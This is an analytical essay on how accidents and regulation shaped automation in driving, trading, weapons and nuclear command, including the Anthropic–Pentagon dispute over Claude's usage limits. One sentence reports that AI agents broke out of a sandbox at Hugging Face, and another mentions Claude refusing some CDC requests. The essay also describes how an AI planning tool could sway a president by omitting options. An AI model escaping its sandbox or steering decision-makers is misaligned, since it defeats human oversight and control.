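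In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, the second interruption that year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways from late July. By November they were entering construction zones again. California's DMV noted that the new incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

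Waymo's attempt to make its cars stop for school buses may also have failed. It recalled the cars in December 2025 because some had passed buses that were letting children on or off. NHTSA is now investigating whether the new software worked, since most of the violations it knows about came after Waymo said every car had it (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

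The DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars but let Waymo's keep driving on ordinary streets, where they had most of their experience and passengers. According to Freedom Bunker, new state rules from April 2026 allow targeted restrictions like Waymo's. A regulator that can remove one function may act sooner than one that can only close the whole service, because a mistaken decision would do everyone less harm. But a targeted restriction also lets the rest of the service keep growing.

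#### Did the safer companies win because they were safer?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and find that the safer companies have been more successful in the market. They believe safety was part of the reason. If they are right, operators of other critical systems have a strong commercial reason to be careful with AI.

The evidence partly supports the essay's account of Cruise. The company lost its main market within hours of an order that cited unsafe cars. But California suspended Cruise's licence, rather than revoking it as the essay says, and invited the company to fix the problems. General Motors made the final decision more than a year later, and money was a large part of the reason. Cruise's lack of candour may have hurt the company as much as the crash did.

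The link is weaker for Uber. It sold its self-driving unit almost three years after the death in Tempe, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for its ordinary rides and the unit had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The crash delayed Uber's self-driving work and damaged its reputation, but nobody can know whether the company would have continued that work if it had been more careful.

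Besides being cautious, Waymo has had a very rich parent company since it began as a Google project in 2009. That money paid for years of slow testing, so wealth may explain both Waymo's safety and its success. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Tesla as aggressive, yet it is expanding its robotaxi service. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

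Four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. Unsafe companies lost business because officials stopped their cars, and there is little sign that passengers compared crash rates and switched to a safer service. The DMV could act because a robotaxi company needs a permit and everyone can see where its cars have gone. Most utilities need no permit to connect an AI to their breakers, so they would not face the same penalty for being careless.

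### Financial trading

The Toronto Stock Exchange introduced computerised trading in 1977. The New York Stock Exchange kept much of its trading on the floor for almost thirty more years. Its members owned the exchange until 2006, and many of them earned their living on the floor. Once trading moved to computers, algorithms could decide when to trade, at what price and in what quantity, far too fast for a person to approve each order.

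#### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. A joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, attributes the fall to a nervous market and one large order. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

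The algorithm's rule was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so resales of its own contracts could make it sell faster. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sold 900 in the next. If the market traded 50,000, it sold 4,500, just when the market was least able to absorb them. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, so the volume rose although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these firms exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

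An automatic safeguard then paused trading on the futures exchange for five seconds because it had detected that further orders would push the price too far. When trading resumed, prices stopped falling and began to recover, but many individual shares were still in trouble. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People still disagree about the causes. The futures exchange disputed how much the large order mattered, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Nobody seriously proposed going back to human traders. Exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced that rule with price bands that rise and fall with the market. The SEC also required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

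#### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order of October 2013 explains how this happened.

1. Knight wrote new code for a programme that was starting at the New York Stock Exchange that day. A technician copied it to seven of the company's eight servers and missed the last one.
2. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it.
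3. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell that they had been filled.
4. Staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Those then started to run the old function too.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent 97 internal emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not treat such messages as alarms. The company also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it.

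Knight's case suggests that self-interest is not enough to prevent accidents. Almost the whole loss fell on the company, which needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year. Under the model of the operator's choice, this gave Knight a strong reason to be careful, but the company did not know that an accident was likely.

The case also shows the limits of adding safeguards after an accident. The SEC's rule on automatic checks was already in force, but Knight had not followed it properly. The SEC fined the company $12 million, its first penalty under that rule. In 2014 it set stricter standards for the computer systems of exchanges and clearing houses, but these don't apply to ordinary brokers such as Knight, and algorithmic trading continued as before.

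A pre-trade limit works like the simple monitor that keeps an aircraft away from the ground. The algorithm can propose any order, but a small program blocks those that are too large or would use too much of the firm's money. Trading halts play a similar role for a whole market, though they can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price because traders could not see what the shares they held were worth.

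### Do accidents end automation?

None of these nine failures ended automation across an industry, but in six of them people took some authority back from the machine. The MAX was grounded for 20 months, and drivers returned to the trains in Yokohama and Washington. Uber and Cruise suspended their self-driving cars, and Waymo stopped using freeways. Only the crash at Amsterdam, the Flash Crash and Knight's loss led to new safeguards without a similar pullback. The claim that accidents add safeguards more often than they end automation is therefore right for whole industries, but it leaves out how often operators had to restrict or suspend their automated systems.

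Retreating from automation was easiest where the old way of working still existed. Washington's metro, for example, still had its drivers. By 2010 the stock market's volume was too large for any group of people to handle by hand, so regulators instead paused trading for minutes at a time.

People even give machines more authority after some accidents. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although an automatic warning system had signalled them to climb. International rules afterwards made clear that pilots should follow the warning system when the two conflict. Control room operators could likewise give an AI more authority after a blackout it had correctly warned about.

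### What the famous cases leave out

Famous accidents are a poor sample of automation's effects. Investigators write long reports when automation fails dramatically, but not when a cautious manager turns a system down, so a list of accidents leaves out many of the restriction view's successes. It also leaves out collisions that a machine prevented by braking in time.

Technologies that people gave up are also easy to overlook. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power, which lost much of its potential in many countries because of a public backlash. The Fukushima accident in Japan hastened Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Nuclear power is not a form of automation, but it shows that fear of accidents can lead people to abandon a useful technology when they have alternatives. Automation can also disappear quietly, as when United Airlines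 switched off Denver airport's automated baggage system in 2005 because carrying bags the ordinary way was cheaper.

Most of the long delays also come from counting from early, limited systems. The mail trains of 1927 carried no passengers, and the car of 1995 could not have handled a city street. The delays would be shorter if measured from when each system was good enough for its eventual job, but nobody can measure well how much shorter.

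### From single functions to general-purpose AI

Fixed-function automation is a fairly good guide to how organisations will behave when the software is a language model, because companies and regulators will respond to similar pressures. Boeing hurried because of a competitor, Uber removed a second person to simplify its tests, and EASA asked for evidence.

This history is a worse guide to how easily advanced AI could be repaired. Engineers could state what was wrong with MCAS in a sentence and change the rule. Waymo's cars are closer to modern AI because they learned much of their driving from data. Two of Waymo's repairs seem not to have solved the problem the first time. A general-purpose model could be even harder to correct because updates can have side effects.

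Delays may also be shorter for advanced AI. Railways had to rebuild stations and signals before trains could run without drivers, but a general-purpose agent could use the same screens and keyboards as the staff. That would remove much of the cost of conversion, which delayed driverless trains at least as much as any safety rule did. Proving safety would still take as long as before, so delays would shrink less in industries that require it.

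The older machines also did one job in one place, whereas many utilities, hospitals and telecoms companies might rely on the same AI model. Withdrawing it after an accident would then disrupt them all at once, and each would have a reason to ask for an exception. Unlike MCAS, AI agents can look for ways around their limits, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did with their sandbox.

Society can learn from accidents only if it survives the first one. The Flash Crash lasted minutes, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied thousands of crashes, none of which threatened a whole country the way a blackout lasting weeks might.

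| Case | What people delegated | Delay after it was possible | What caused the delay | What changed after an accident | Did delegation shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Landing, mainly in fog | 28 years to the first with passengers | Proof of safety, airport equipment | Calls for better altimeters and autothrottle | No |
| 737 MAX | Pushing the nose down | Almost none | Nothing much; competition hurried it | Two sensors, limits on MCAS, simulator training | Yes, grounded for 20 months, with less authority since |
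| One pilot in the cruise | Part of the second pilot's work | Not yet allowed | No proof of equal safety | No accident | Does not apply |
| Driverless metros | All the driving | 54 years from mail trains to an urban line | Conversion costs, unions | Repairs in Yokohama | For about three months |
| Washington metro | Driving, with a person in the cab | None; automatic from its opening in 1976 | Nothing much | Return to manual driving | Yes, for 15 years |
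| Main-line trains | Mostly emergency braking | Most still have drivers | Mixed traffic, old signals, small savings, unions | Compulsory automatic braking in the US | No, it grew |
| Uber | Driving, with a person watching | 23 years from the 1995 trip to the fatal test | Rare and awkward situations | Second person and emergency brakes restored | Yes, and Uber later sold the unit |
| Cruise | All the driving | About 27 years to a public service | The same | California suspended its permits | Yes, permanently for its robotaxis |
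| Waymo | All the driving | 25 years to a public service | The same | Recalls and freeway bans | On freeways only; it grew elsewhere |
| Flash Crash | Timing, price and size of trades | About 30 years to dominate in New York | Members with jobs on the trading floor | Trading halts, checks before each order | No |
| Knight Capital | Sending customers' orders | The same | The same | A fine, stricter standards for exchanges | No |

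## Do the barriers hold for weapons and nuclear command?

Armed forces have weaker reasons than power companies to keep AI from directly controlling their systems, and few outsiders can stop them from allowing it. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves have been in service for decades, and American policy allows more of them. Governments have been most willing to promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that promise covers only the decision itself, and AI could still shape the warnings and plans a leader relies on to make it.

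### Why armed forces have less reason to wait

Delay can be more dangerous for a military than for a power company, which loses some savings if it adopts an AI a year late. A warship that takes ten seconds too long to recognise a missile may sink. Enemies can also interfere with human control. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone.

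In the earlier model of the operator's choice, war raises *B*, the benefit of delegation, and lowers *s*, the share of the harm that the operator pays for. For example, a family abroad can rarely sue the army that bombed its house by mistake.

Military leaders can also turn the fear of blame that makes a utility's managers cautious into a reason to act. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This makes refusing a request more trouble than approving it, though the rules on when forces may use these systems haven't changed.

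Outside review is weak too. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. The Pentagon writes the rules for its own weapons, much as the FAA oversees its own air traffic control. The Pentagon can also keep the evidence secret. In the game of two power companies, a regulator could make human approval worthwhile by fining whichever company dropped it, but no regulator has that power over two rival states.

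Commanders still have their own reasons for caution. They want weapons whose behaviour they can predict, and an automatic weapon can kill their own side.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects and can launch missiles at it. The crew can approve each launch or set the system to fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A human had approved one of the shootings, while the other apparently happened in automatic mode.

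On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the Patriot's electronic identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily check with headquarters, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

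The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad for Iraq, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been a mistake if the target had been a real missile. Although the crew had formal authority over the launch, almost all their information about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

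Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the second shooting in his book *Army of None* (2018). Commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby, but this safeguard failed within ten days. On 2 April a Patriot appeared to detect a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. She expected to make a separate decision about firing, but one battery was in automatic mode and fired without a further order once its launchers were ready, killing the pilot of an American F/A-18.

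#### Why rare mistakes mattered

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. Its 0.01% error rate in a test of individual classifications would give a crew little idea of how often to doubt an alarm.

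The board wanted crews to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army kept automatic firing because a crew may be unable to approve shots fast enough against a volley of missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, argued in 2017 that the Army's training still did not prepare crews well enough to supervise such a system.

More human control would not always have saved lives. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A machine with more authority might have held fire. Together, the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases support giving crews independent information more than they support always trusting either people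 or machines.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person can override it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy radars in a certain area for an hour might satisfy the human-judgment requirement, even if the weapon then chooses which radars to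 attack.

The directive also does not define "appropriate", which the Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both criticise. American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that protects a ship from missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But it leaves the Pentagon to decide whether it has met its own standard.

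Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and vehicles against fast or massed attacks. A Patriot missile system in automatic mode could therefore avoid the senior officials' review, although the human-judgement clause would still apply.

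The directive has other gaps. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA. It also does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, and it may not cover software that recommends targets to a person, even if the person accepts every recommendation.

#### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how its forces choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). The guidance describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

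A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the guidance, which mostly describes the future. The guidance is still strong evidence for the expansion view, because the Pentagon itself expects to replace human approval with monitoring. Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon plans to manage the change.

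In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons (Formosa Deportiva, 2026, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story). That deadline fell in September, so the 2023 directive may have since been revised. A revision might start with definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

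The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders say performance in competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems they expand and which they cut (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

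Requiring weapons to be proven in combat can eliminate those that don't work, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. A unit can count the tanks it destroyed more easily than the civilians it mistook for soldiers.

### Talks on a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. Its recent drafts would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over others. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the American directive.

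The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Its mandate was to report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, so a protocol agreed in November could not bind any state before May 2027, and would then bind only the states that joined.

The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress on autonomous weapons, which shows that most governments want rules. But the United States and Russia, two of the countries whose weapons matter most, voted against it, although the United States had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

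### Can a developer's terms bind a state?

Even if the state regulates itself, the company that supplies the AI might impose limits. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 began as a dispute about such limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in unusual detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 to be allowed all lawful uses, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

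Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An AI might, for example, combine location records, purchases and messages that no team of analysts would have time to connect.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. If he described the offer accurately, it would be unworkable for a commander under attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. MeriTalk reports that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later said control of the military belonged to the president and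 the department, "not a tech company".

#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. It noted that a day after the formal designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" about a possible contract. The court also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. But it stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

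On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

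At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a fair worry about any general-purpose model in a weapon, but it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

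On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling would let a law aimed at hostile foreigners be used against any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to hear the case. In the meantime, Anthropic cannot work on defence contracts, but other federal agencies can use its products.

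#### What the limits could do

Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in the contract. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have known if an officer had connected the model to an armed drone.

Training gives a developer more power, because a model can learn to refuse a task. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. But the appeals court treated the possibility of such refusals as a reason to exclude the company. If a developer's limit works, it therefore gives a state a reason to buy from someone else, and if it doesn't, the state can easily ignore it.

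OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet in January 2026 Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use. The two are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's limits cover only what the Pentagon considers unlawful or doesn't plan to do. The contracts might still restrain an officer who wanted to go further, but only if OpenAI found out and was willing to lose the customer.

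Developers' terms can therefore delay a state and make it explain itself in court. They are much weaker against a government that has other suppliers. If every capable developer insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have to accept it, build its own model or force a company to cooperate. In February, Hegseth threatened to force cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

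### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the two countries had said so together. The table compares the statement with other commitments.

| Commitment | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | A later president can change it |
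| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No definition of human control and no means of checking it |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision | States a policy, with no penalty |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Human control and the risks of AI throughout nuclear command | Not binding, and most nuclear-armed states did not support it |

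Britain and France made a commitment similar to the American one in 2022. Russia has made no equally clear promise. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and others in Congress proposed a stronger law that would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill before the congressional term ended.

The UN's disarmament committee adopted the nuclear resolution by 115 votes to 8, with the United States voting against it. A government can therefore accept the principle of human control but refuse to let other countries define it.

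These promises are hard to enforce, but leaders have good reasons to keep them. A mistaken launch could destroy the leader's own country, so in this case the person deciding would suffer much of the harm. Few presidents would want to give away their greatest power. A country with missile submarines at sea also gains little from an instant response, because an enemy could not destroy them all in a first strike. The restriction view is stronger here than for any other weapon, but its strength depends on leaders believing that they and their forces would survive long enough to respond.

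#### Perimeter

Soviet leaders were less sure of that. In the early 1980s they feared that American missiles could kill them before they had time to order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked:

1. In a crisis, leaders or senior commanders activated the system.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
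3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to retaliate.
5. If the officers chose to do so, they launched special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Accounts differ mainly on the fifth step. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, said planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. According to other accounts, the system could have launched without the officers. Perimeter's Western nickname, "Dead Hand", fits the automatic version better. The system's current condition is also uncertain, although the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty.

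If Yarynich was right, even a government preparing for its own destruction kept a person in the final decision, which supports the restriction view. But with their superiors apparently dead, the officers in the bunker would have had only minutes to act and little information beyond the sensor readings, so they might have had no more real authority than the Patriot crew.

Perimeter may also have made war less likely, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning of attack. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter enemies who did not know it existed.

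### Warning, targeting and planning

A person can make the launch decision while relying on AI for almost all the information behind it. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and once officials have checked the warning and reached the president, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. An AI that combined the sensor data and drafted the options could save time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help leaders decide faster but must never make the decision for them.

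The Pentagon is already building a network of AI agents for conventional battle management and targeting, and says human judgement will remain at the centre of every targeting decision. A similar planning tool for nuclear forces might show a president three possible strikes, with the likely deaths from each. If the tool left out the option of waiting, or made it less prominent, it could influence the president's decision without having permission to launch anything.

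In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the engines of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He had no authority to launch anything, but his superiors would have relied on his report.

A good AI might have recognised the reflections. But no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train and test a warning system on simulated attacks, and it could still make mistakes that no test had revealed. Its record on past alarms would not show whether it could detect an attack, because all of those alarms were false and an AI that always answered "false alarm" would have been right every time.

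The US-Chinese statement covers none of this work. The 2022 American policy does, because it extends to actions that inform the president's decision, but it doesn't specify what the person in the loop must be able to check.

The United States already guards against false alarms by looking for confirmation of an attack from both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. Suppose each system raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one AI interpreted the data from both and made the same mistake about each, leaders could receive a "confirmed" false alarm about every three years. They could keep most of the protection by letting AI analyse the satellite data and leaving the radar data to older software and people who had not seen the AI's answer.
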